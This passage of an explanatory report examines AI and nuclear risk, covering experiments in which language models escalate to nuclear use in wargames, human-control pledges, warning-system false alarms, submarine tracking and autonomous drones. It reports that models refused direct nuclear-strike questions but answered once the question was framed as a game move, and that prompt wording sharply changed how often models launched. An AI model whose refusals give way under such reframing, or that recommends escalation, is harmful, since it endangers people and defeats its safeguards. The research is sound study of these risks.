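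Rivera and colleagues say that people in comparable games tend to be more cautious than their models were. Research cited by Lamparth and colleagues also found that the use of nuclear weapons increased in early wargames when the US military replaced human players with computer models. But neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same test, so nobody knows how often experts would have chosen nuclear weapons in those experiments.

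Comparing the models with Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 would be unfair, because both leaders knew that millions of people might die. People who play wargames do not face real stakes either, and may be bolder than they would be in office. But a leader in a real crisis would feel stakes that the model would not, so its advice could differ from the leader's judgement even if it matched what people do in games.

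### How the game shapes the answer

Payne's rules penalized restraint. In each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that the other side faced annihilation. Models that escalated under these conditions were partly responding to the game's incentives.

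*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where only one of two invented countries has nuclear weapons. A launch wins immediately, and the opponent cannot retaliate. The prompt tells the model that its leaders expect it to win, and does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Each model made a single decision 30 times in each of 12 conditions, which combined three strategic positions with four languages.

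GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 launched at least 83 percent of the time in every condition. Because the rules made launching the best move, these rates are better evidence of how readily the models played to win than of how they would advise a president. Claude Opus 4.6's results are more informative. It never launched when its country was already winning, even though a launch would have removed all remaining risk, but it launched 90 percent of the time in English when its country was losing.

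All of this year's nuclear experiments included GPT-5.2, and how often it escalated depended heavily on the experiment's design. It launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs under every condition. In Payne's game, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of open-ended games and in all games with a deadline. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, it recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. A rate from one experiment should therefore not be assumed to hold in a military headquarters.

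This weakens the claim that language models have a built-in tendency to choose nuclear war, but it is not entirely reassuring. Wargaming is one of the most likely military uses of these models, and a planner who sets up a wargame will naturally describe a strike as a move. A real military staff may also tell a model to find a way to win before a deadline. The refusals Touchent encountered disappeared once the question was framed as a game, so they would not be a dependable safeguard.

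### Prompts and settings that change escalation

Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral game with one small model, Mistral 7B, to see whether users could reduce escalation themselves. They changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and added short instructions to the prompt. They ran each version ten times. The table also includes changes from other experiments, some of which increased escalation.

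| Change | Model | Effect | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | Mistral 7B | Average escalation score fell 38%, from 6.37 to 3.96 | Elbaum and Panter |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | Mistral 7B | Fell 48%, to 3.33 | Elbaum and Panter |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | Mistral 7B | Fell 8% | Elbaum and Panter |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | Mistral 7B | Fell 28%, to 4.61 | Elbaum and Panter |
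| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | Mistral 7B | Fell 57%, to 2.76 | Elbaum and Panter |
| Instruction to write all analysis in English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, when winning | Launches rose from 40% to 93% | Touchent |
| The same instruction, but for Japanese | Claude Sonnet 4.6, when winning | Launches were 37%, against 93% with English analysis | Touchent |
| Sentences on national survival and a strategic nuclear strike | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points | Jensen and colleagues |

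The instruction to think about de-escalation also ended nuclear use, though the ten ordinary runs had included only about six nuclear actions. These are large effects for changes that cost nothing and need no technical skill. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment covered one small model, and even the best versions still escalated over the 14 days. It also didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A lower temperature makes a model more predictable, but if its most likely answer is a bad one, users will get that answer more often. No experiment here tested whether the de-escalation instruction still works when a deadline is close, which is when Payne's results suggest it would matter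 most.

If 50 careful words can halve escalation, a similar amount of careless or hostile wording might double it. In Touchent's game, merely telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write its analysis in English more than doubled its launches. The extra sentences in the benchmark had smaller effects, and five of the eight models showed no significant change. Switching languages does not reliably reduce launches either. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of runs in English when it was winning, 13 percent in Japanese, and 100 percent in French and Portuguese.

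Further training can have a larger effect than prompts. In Rivera and colleagues' game, GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4-Base, which lacks that training, did so in about 7 percent of its actions. Payne suspects that such training makes a model less likely to escalate but doesn't rule escalation out, which would explain why GPT-5.2 held back until a deadline approached. Outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training.

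### Testing a system before anyone relies on it

Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that staff will use, since its instructions, documents and tools may change how the underlying model behaves. Several results would show that a deployed system has the problem:

- It recommends force more often than experienced officers do in the same scenarios, according to reviewers who don't know which answers came from software.
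- Its advice becomes much more forceful when testers add a deadline and change nothing else.
- Rewording a question, or just asking it again, often turns advice to wait into advice to attack.
- Staffs that use the system choose more forceful actions than similar staffs that work without it.

The last result would be the most important, because a model's advice can only cause a war if people act on it. Testing this would require an exercise that randomly assigns teams to work with or without the system. Experiments so far have tested models alone or compared them with people, but have not measured how a model's advice changes people's decisions. If teams with the system chose no more force than the others, even under a deadline, there would be much less reason to worry.

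Testers would also need to run each scenario many times. If a system never recommends a nuclear threat in 300 runs of a scenario, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. After ten such runs, they could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 26 percent.

No public US rule appears to require such a test before a command uses a model for strategic advice. The test methods that NSPM-11 called for could include escalation, but its general standards aren't enough, because a model can be reliable and easy to control and still recommend force too readily. The Political Declaration's commitment to testing is voluntary.

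The case for leaving commanders to judge a model's advice is fairly strong, because they can reject bad advice and human advisers don't take formal escalation tests either. But a senior officer has usually spent decades in exercises and operations where colleagues could see how that officer judged risk. A commander has no such record for a new model, and the developer may replace the model before the staff has had time to learn how it tends to respond.

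## AI in nuclear warning and command, and in the hunt for nuclear forces

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Computers do some of the work in every part of it. A leader who asked a language model for advice in a nuclear crisis would already be relying on other software that had interpreted the sensor data and flagged a possible missile attack. Older AI techniques are already in use in nuclear command and control, according to *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), a study of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but deep learning would bring larger and different problems. Engineers can usually trace how a hand-written rule produced an alarm, but this is much harder for a model that learned its rules from data.

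The public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, points out. But it is still possible to separate three uses, which could lead to catastrophe in different ways:

- **Classifying warning data.** Software judges whether a flash of heat is a missile launch, a fire or sunlight on a cloud. The danger is a false alarm that leaders believe.
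- **Preparing options or orders.** Software proposes targets, plans a cruise missile's route or drafts the choices that a leader will see. The danger is that the leader approves a decision that the software has largely made.
- **Finding an enemy's nuclear forces.** Software searches sonar recordings for submarines, or satellite images for mobile missile launchers. This can be dangerous even if the software works perfectly, because a country that expects to lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early.

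### What the promises of human control cover

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons. China could let software judge whether an attack was under way, or the United States could let software choose targets, without violating it. The statement is also not legally binding, and Biden left office two months later.

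Other promises are broader. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, like the now-lapsed NSM-25 rule, promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. That covers at least some warning systems, but a later US administration can drop this promise. France and the United Kingdom have made a similar promise about their own decisions.

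Even the broader wording does not specify what the human has to do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a chain in which AI handles everything from the satellite data to a high-confidence recommendation, and a national leader then decides. A human is in the loop, but has no other information with which to judge the recommendation. The article argues that phrases such as "meaningful human control" are better because they at least direct attention to the person's role, though the similar phrase in Directive 3000.09 remains vague.

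The UN General Assembly tried to go further with Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight over nuclear command systems as a whole, including those that contain AI, and urges nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice. Mexico proposed the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

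The Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

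France and the United Kingdom therefore voted against a text that cites their own promise with approval. A government could vote against it without wanting less human control. It might object to other parts, such as the call for total elimination of nuclear weapons, or to the Assembly telling it how to run its arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime" for AI, but the delegation was explaining its vote on a broader resolution about military AI. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5.

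Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. On December 4, 2026, 75 countries that have no nuclear weapons and are committed to abolishing them also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

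The table shows what each promise or rule covers if one reads the words as they stand.

| Promise or rule | Launch decision | Warning data | Options and targets | Finding enemy forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, where "critical to informing" the president | Partly | No |
| French and British promise | Yes | Yes, in similar words | Partly | No |
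| Section 1638 of the 2025 US defence act | Mainly the execution of a decision | Only through a general line on nuclear safeguards | No | No |
| Resolution 80/23, not binding | Yes | Yes, as part of command systems | Partly | No |

The last column is empty because a drone that listens for a rival's submarines is not part of anyone's nuclear command system. Software that attacks satellites in a conventional war is also outside those systems, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives it as an example of how AI could add to nuclear risk. If an AI system had authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons, and those satellites also served nuclear forces, their owner might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

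### The two Senate proposals

The Senate Armed Services Committee's proposed ban on AI launch decisions would turn the most widely shared promise into law, but it covers the one step that no government has announced plans to automate.

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would restrict AI at an earlier step than the committee's text does. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon, or to execute a launch or detonation. For example, it would apparently forbid planners to use AI to choose which of a rival's 300 missile silos to attack with 200 warheads, whereas the committee's text would allow this as long as a person decided whether to launch.

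The ban's scope is less clear. Another section of Gillibrand's bill allows AI to support analysis, prioritisation and recommendations, as long as it does not replace accountable human judgment. If the software ranks the 300 silos and a planner accepts the first 200, a lawyer could call that either a selection or a recommendation. The bill also lists AI selection of nuclear targets among the "high-consequence" uses that need senior approval, although a later section bans it outright. Congress would have to remove that contradiction to make the ban dependable.

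Neither proposal bans AI in warning. But Gillibrand's bill would let the Secretary of Defense designate further high-consequence uses, and its definition of such uses mentions nuclear command, control and communications. If the secretary designated warning software, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. Before approval, the Pentagon would have to test the software under realistic conditions, document how it can fail, and prepare fallback procedures. The accountable officials would need enough information to understand, as far as technically feasible, the basis for the system's important outputs.

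For a warning system, that last condition could be more useful than a ban on AI making launch decisions, because it would give someone a reason to doubt an alarm. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

### Why most alarms would be false

A very accurate warning system can still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that one in every 100,000 events that software examines is a real attack. The software detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm for one in 1,000 harmless events. By Bayes' rule, which combines how rare something is with how good the evidence for it is, the chance that an alarm is real is:

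P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

About 1 percent of the alarms would be real. In ten million events there would be 100 attacks, and the warning software would catch 99 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. These figures are invented, and the assumed rate of attacks is surely much too high, since no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. At a more realistic rate, an even smaller share of alarms would be real.

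The next table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| As above | 1% |
| The software detects 99.9% of attacks | 1% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| A crisis makes attacks more likely, at 1 in 1,000 events | 50% |
| The same crisis also raises false alarms to 1 in 100 | 9% |
| A second, independent check of equal accuracy agrees | 91% |
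| A second check agrees, but a tenth of false alarms fool both | 9% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, but improving detection hardly helps, so a model's low rate of missed launches is the less useful number for a developer to advertise. The crisis rows are more worrying. Leaders are right to take an alarm more seriously when tension is high, but rivals also move forces, hold exercises and jam sensors at such times, which can raise the rate of false alarms.

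The last two rows show why the United States has long wanted two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, usually infrared satellites that detect the launch and radars that detect the missiles in flight. An error in one should not appear in the other. If one AI model combines both feeds and reports a single confidence level, the officer on duty may be unable to tell whether the two sensors agree or an error in one has skewed the result.

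Testing can't settle the matter either. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 harmless events in a row without a false alarm. They may be able to collect that many, but they can't collect data on real attacks, so they have to train and test detection on simulations. Nobody knows how closely those simulations resemble what an enemy would do.

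### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a computer that was running live operations. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president aboard. Officers then contacted the radar and satellite sites, which had detected nothing.

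*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that an AI system that merged all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the 1979 training tape as a real attack. A realistic training tape imitates every sensor, so only someone who looked beyond the sensor data could recognise the mistake. That seems right for a system that received the same data as the screens. But the radars and satellites were working normally, and a program connected directly to them could have noticed within seconds that the screens showed missiles the sensors had not detected.

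Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

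A modern classifier trained on years of recorded cloud reflections might have dismissed the signals at once, but in 1983 the system was new and had few such recordings. A model trained mostly on simulated launches could have labelled the unfamiliar pattern a launch with high confidence. Petrov relied on something outside the satellite data, his expectation that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles. Engineers could give software a similar rule, but an enemy who knew the rule could evade it by sending a small first wave.

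Petrov later admitted that he had been far from certain, and another officer might have passed the alarm up the chain, so these two stories do not show that people are reliable. In both cases, it helped to have a source of information separate from the one that had failed, and a few minutes to use it. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half that. If AI classifies a signal two minutes sooner, people can use that time for another check, but they can lose it if leaders come to expect a faster decision.

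### Preparing options and orders

In every known system of nuclear command, the leader's order passes down a chain of people who are also responsible for preventing unauthorized launches. AI could help with work before and after that order. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* mentions planning a cruise missile's flight path before a conflict and suggesting courses of action to commanders during one.

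Using AI to plan flight paths and using it to list options in a crisis carry very different risks. Planners can check a flight path for months, and a bad one mostly endangers the mission. A list of options in a crisis might get two minutes of attention. That leaves little time to notice if it omits waiting or backing down, which language models often failed to choose in simulated nuclear crises.

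Software that prepares a strike order in advance can also make launching easier than waiting. If a system kept a complete strike plan up to date and needed only the president's approval, everyone in the chain would still act, so the system would meet the principle of positive human action in section 1638. But a president who wanted to change the plan would have to slow the whole process down.

NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, includes automated retaliation among the possible uses of AI. The idea predates modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker if an attack killed the leadership, though it apparently kept those officers in the chain of command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says that no serious proposal has emerged to let a computer decide whether to launch,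 but Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin came close in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They suggested that shrinking warning times might require an AI system that detects an attack and directs a response decided in advance.

Their reasoning has some force. If a country's leaders might die before they could respond, an automatic reply could convince an enemy that killing them would not prevent retaliation. But it would also remove the person who might doubt a false alarm. A country worried about losing its leaders can instead give them more time, for example by relying on missiles that would survive an attack, though that depends on whether an enemy can find the missiles.

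### How well AI can find hidden forces

Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons so that no first strike can destroy them all. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) counts AI-powered uncrewed vessels that trail missile submarines among the main nuclear risks from military AI. Navies keep their best tracking results secret, so outsiders must judge this risk mostly from physics and older programmes.

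Seawater blocks radio and absorbs light within a short distance, which leaves sound as the main way to find a submarine from far away. During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked noisy Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed, until the Soviet Union built quieter submarines. AI can pick a faint, repeated sound out of hours of recordings, or combine weak signals from many sensors. It can't recover a sound too faint for the sensors to record.

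Finding submarines depends as much on the size of the ocean as on the quality of the software. Suppose a submarine patrols an area of 5 million square kilometres. A sensor that can detect it within one kilometre covers about 3 square kilometres, so monitoring the whole area at once would take around 1.6 million sensors. If better software extended the range to 10 kilometres, it would take about 16,000. That is still a huge network, but a rich country could consider building it.

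Following a submarine from its port is more practical than searching an ocean. In 2016 the United States launched *Sea Hunter*, an unarmed, uncrewed experimental ship meant to follow quiet diesel-electric submarines for long periods. A similar ship could legally follow a missile submarine through international waters, and Directive 3000.09 would not apply to it.

Experts disagree about whether submarines will remain hard to find. Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University, in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, even allowing for countermeasures. Owen Cote, in a 2019 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, expected American missile submarines to remain very hard to find. Geography partly explains the disagreement. American submarines can reach deep open water quickly, while submarines that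 must pass through narrow straits leave a hunter a much smaller area to watch.

Land-based mobile missiles have also been hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors have improved greatly since then. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night, and image-recognition models can search far more pictures than human analysts can. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon was funding secret research on using AI to find hidden missile launchers. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making all nuclear forces easier to destroy.

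In a hypothetical example, a mobile launcher drives at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Analysts take 30 minutes to find it in a satellite image, and the attacking missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If AI found the launcher in the image instantly, only the flight time would remain, and the area would shrink to about 2,800 square kilometres. The attacker would still need to track the launcher during the flight and steer the missile towards it.

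A country can also respond when its nuclear forces are being hunted. It can hide launchers in tunnels, move them when satellites are out of view, or send them out with decoys that look the same from above. Its submarines can release devices that imitate their sound, and its warships can keep away drones that try to trail the submarines. Since image and sound classifiers learn from examples, the country may fool them by changing a launcher's outline or a submarine's noise just before a war, when the hunter has no time to retrain them. It might also respond in dangerous ways, such as building more warheads, giving submarine captains authority to launch on their own, or planning to fire its missiles as soon as it receives warning of an attack.

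### Why a vulnerable force rewards striking first

Suppose a country has 10 missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 10 are lost is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99 percent, the chance of losing all 10 rises to about 90 percent. Better tracking that adds only nine percentage points to the chance for each submarine can therefore make an attacker much more likely to destroy them all.

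A 90 percent chance of destroying all of an opponent's missile submarines would still leave a 10 percent chance that at least one survives, and a single American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each. A sane leader would not accept those odds in peacetime, but might if they believed that nuclear war was about to start anyway and that striking first could reduce the damage.

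The calculation assumes that the submarines' fates are independent, which is unlikely. All 10 may have pumps with the same fault, which makes the same noise, or use the same codes, so that one discovery exposes them all. In the extreme case, the tracking method works against either every submarine or none. If it has a 90 percent chance of working, each submarine still has a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of losing all 10 rises from 35 percent to 90 percent.

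A shared cause can also work against the attacker, because one decoy design that fools the software may protect the whole fleet. The attacker would discover this only after starting a nuclear war. Destroying submarines at slightly different times would warn the remaining ones. The United Kingdom and France may each have only one missile submarine on patrol, so the chance of either country losing its entire nuclear force at sea is the chance of losing that one submarine.

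In a crisis, leaders who believe that a rival can find their submarines, even wrongly, will fear losing them and may launch their missiles first. The rival's leaders can guess this, which gives them a reason to strike even sooner and makes the first side's fear more reasonable. A war could begin this way without either side wanting it, which is known as inadvertent escalation.

These fears are hard to correct because a satellite can photograph a new submarine or missile silo, but not an improvement in sonar software. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that states could not verify an agreement to limit AI in this area even with intrusive inspections, because a determined cheat could disguise what a program does. This may be too pessimistic about the whole problem, since an agreement could limit visible equipment instead. For example, it could keep tracking vessels out of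 agreed patrol areas, and each side could watch for violations with its own ships. That would not stop a navy from analysing old recordings with better software, but hunting submarines also requires sensors in the water.

Tracking submarines also makes warning errors more dangerous. A country with a secure submarine force can ignore a doubtful alarm because it could still retaliate after an attack. If it stops trusting its submarines to survive, it has a stronger reason to launch its missiles on warning. A false alarm is then far more likely to start a war, even if nobody has changed the warning software.

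### Whether states would sabotage a rival's AI

A government that fears losing its retaliatory force could also attack the AI research behind the threat. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a broader version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of AI far more capable than people could gain overwhelming military power over everyone else, and that its rivals would foresee this and try to prevent it. The rivals could start by spying and covertly sabotaging the computers that train the model, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

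If every major power knows that the others would sabotage a bid for AI dominance, none can expect such a bid to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. They think it already describes the position of the major powers to some extent. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would trigger sabotage, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of their own AI work.

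The analogy with nuclear deterrence is the weakest part of the argument, and *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND, is among the works that question it. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an act that everyone would recognise, whereas sabotage has to come before the feared event, when a rival may only be training a slightly better model. A government would have to wait for proof and risk being too late, or act on suspicion and perhaps attack a project that was no threat.

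Another objection, the subject of Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that rivals may not be able to see how far a project has advanced. Satellites can spot large data centres but not better training methods, and a breakthrough might need no new buildings. Also, sabotage might only delay a project, because the developer could keep copies of the model elsewhere and spread the work over many sites.

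Defenders of the argument can reply that deterrence has never required certainty. A government that thinks sabotage is fairly likely may hold back, and a delay of several months could give rivals time to negotiate or catch up. Defenders can also say that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, so it is better to agree on limits beforehand.

The argument is more convincing about why governments would sabotage rival AI projects than about whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Governments have sabotaged weapons programmes before, as with the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre in the United States or China would kill people in a country that has them, and its leaders might take the strike for the start of a larger attack, particularly if the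 data centre also served the armed forces. Threats meant to prevent a dangerous race could then give both sides a reason to start a war early. The promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not cover the decision to sabotage, even though that decision could lead to nuclear use.

### How AI could make nuclear forces safer

People have caused serious errors in nuclear command, so keeping AI out of it has risks too. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) describes the main hope for machine learning as reducing human error and bias in a crisis, when mistakes matter most. According to NTI, AI could also monitor the health of command systems throughout a crisis and help warning systems describe an attack more accurately. But Rautenbach warns that unaddressed flaws in AI could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

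The best version of this case uses AI only to cast doubt on alarms, never to raise them. In the earlier example, ten million events produced 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose a separate program checks every alarm for signs of a faulty sensor, a training exercise or sunlight on clouds. If it correctly rejects 99 percent of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the real ones, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. The chance that a remaining alarm is real is then about 50 percent, up from 1 percent before the check.

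The drawback is that the program would dismiss one real warning in a hundred. This would matter little to a country with survivable submarines, which could retaliate after the first explosions. But a country that relies on missiles in fixed silos could lose most of its force if the program dismissed a real warning, and its generals would resist such a filter. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* makes the general point that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command apart from the weapons it serves. Getting rid of silo-based missiles would reduce the danger of false alarms with or without AI, but it would also give up whatever those missiles add to deterrence.

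A filter of this kind would also need its own access to the sensors, because one that used the same processed data as the original alarm might have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack. An enemy who learned how the filter worked could try to make a real attack look like a fault, so its designers would have to test it against people trying to fool it.

AI can also help in less dramatic ways, such as predicting when a missile part will fail or detecting attempts to enter a weapons storage site without permission. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests starting with tasks that companies already use AI for, where little is at stake, people have time to review the output, success is easy to measure, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. Maintenance meets nearly all of these conditions, but few of them hold when a system has to classify a possible attack.

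The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that high-risk uses, including systems close to nuclear forces, face stricter approval as the risk rises, independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the software. A warning centre could apply this by running a new model alongside the existing system for several years, with no power to alert anyone. Reviewers could count how often the model would have raised a false alarm and check whether that number rose after each software update. They could also include simulated false alarms in exercises and record how many officers questioned them. If officers questioned fewer of them when using the new model, it could make the centre less safe even if it raised fewer false alarms than the old system.

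## Autonomous forces that react to each other

Officers in a nuclear warning centre usually have at least a few minutes to question an alarm, but a warship's automatic defences may fire within seconds. If a rival's forces also react automatically, the two sides' machines could exchange several rounds of fire before any commander knew that shooting had started. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that escalation could result from the way automated systems, people and incomplete information interact, even if no AI decides on war.

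### What armed forces are fielding

Most military drones are still not autonomous weapons. Human pilots fly most of those in the war between Russia and Ukraine by remote control, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), but jamming gives both sides a reason to automate. Some software, like the Switchblade's guidance system, can finish an attack if the radio link fails. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has also built armed sea drones and says one shot down a Russian fighter jet in May 2025.

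China has much less combat experience with these weapons. Its military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones, and lasers and microwave weapons for destroying drones. Spectators could not tell how autonomously these weapons operate.

The United States is buying small attack drones in large numbers. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a two-year plan in four phases. The first phase was for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, and the last would be for 150,000 at $2,300 each. Another Pentagon office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, works on larger, long-range attack drones that use AI. Its budget was $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

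Some of these drones will work in swarms, coordinating with each other so that one person can direct many. At a US military swarm demonstration in Florida in January 2026, a drone blew up an inflatable tank (pictured in DefenseScoop). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reports that US forces have also used LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone, in the war on Iran.

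The pressure to automate is even greater for defences against drones, because a person can't aim at 50 drones at once. Many of these defences are exempt from Directive 3000.09's senior review. In his November memo on countering drones, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time", and Vincent reports a surge in unauthorised drone flights over US bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms.

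### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new command to build and supply autonomous and robotic forces for the whole US military. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team's leaders set deadlines in a memo of November 30, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, made public two days later:

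- December 4, 2026: send guidance to the forces, and direct the services to create career fields in robotics
- December 31, 2026: confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers
- January 7, 2027: nominate a commander
- October 1, 2027: reach initial operational capability

A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, some of the work could still go ahead, because the memo says the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

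The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces at scale while "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying things that cost more than the drones used to destroy them. The mission does not cover how these forces would interact with a rival's, but mission statements are short, so the omission proves little. The command would bring together drone programmes now scattered across the services, so it would be a sensible place to study these interactions if it were given the job.

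### Approving one weapon at a time

Suppose two nuclear powers, Blue and Red, patrol the same strait with drone boats, and each boat has passed its own country's tests. A steering fault sends one of Blue's boats towards a Red warship. Red's defensive system classifies the boat as an attacker and destroys it. Blue's other boats are programmed to suppress anything that fires on the group, so they attack the launcher, which is on a ship with 200 sailors aboard. All of this could take two minutes, and apart from the steering fault, every machine would have worked as its designers intended.

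Directive 3000.09 would have applied to Blue's boats, and the tests it requires would have covered jamming, decoys and likely enemy actions. But Blue's testers could not run their software against Red's, which Red keeps secret and can change overnight. *Autonomy and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) lists what a rival could not readily verify about an uncrewed system, including whether a person is controlling it remotely and whether it will fire if another vessel comes too close.

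A navy can learn something about the rules a rival's drones follow by provoking the drones and watching how they react. CNAS calls this "stimulative intelligence". It creates a bad incentive to come close to triggering a rival's weapons, since that is the easiest way to find out what would trigger them.

Command responsibility provides some protection here. Blue's commander could have kept the boats farther apart, required approval for any attack on a crewed ship, or kept the boats' weapons switched off until a war began. A prudent commander would probably do at least one of these. But the commander controls only Blue's side of the interaction and would be guessing how the other side's forces would react.

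### The stock-market crash of 2010

People who worry about such exchanges often call them "flash wars", after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 9 percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss in less than an hour. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) recounts this comparison from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*.

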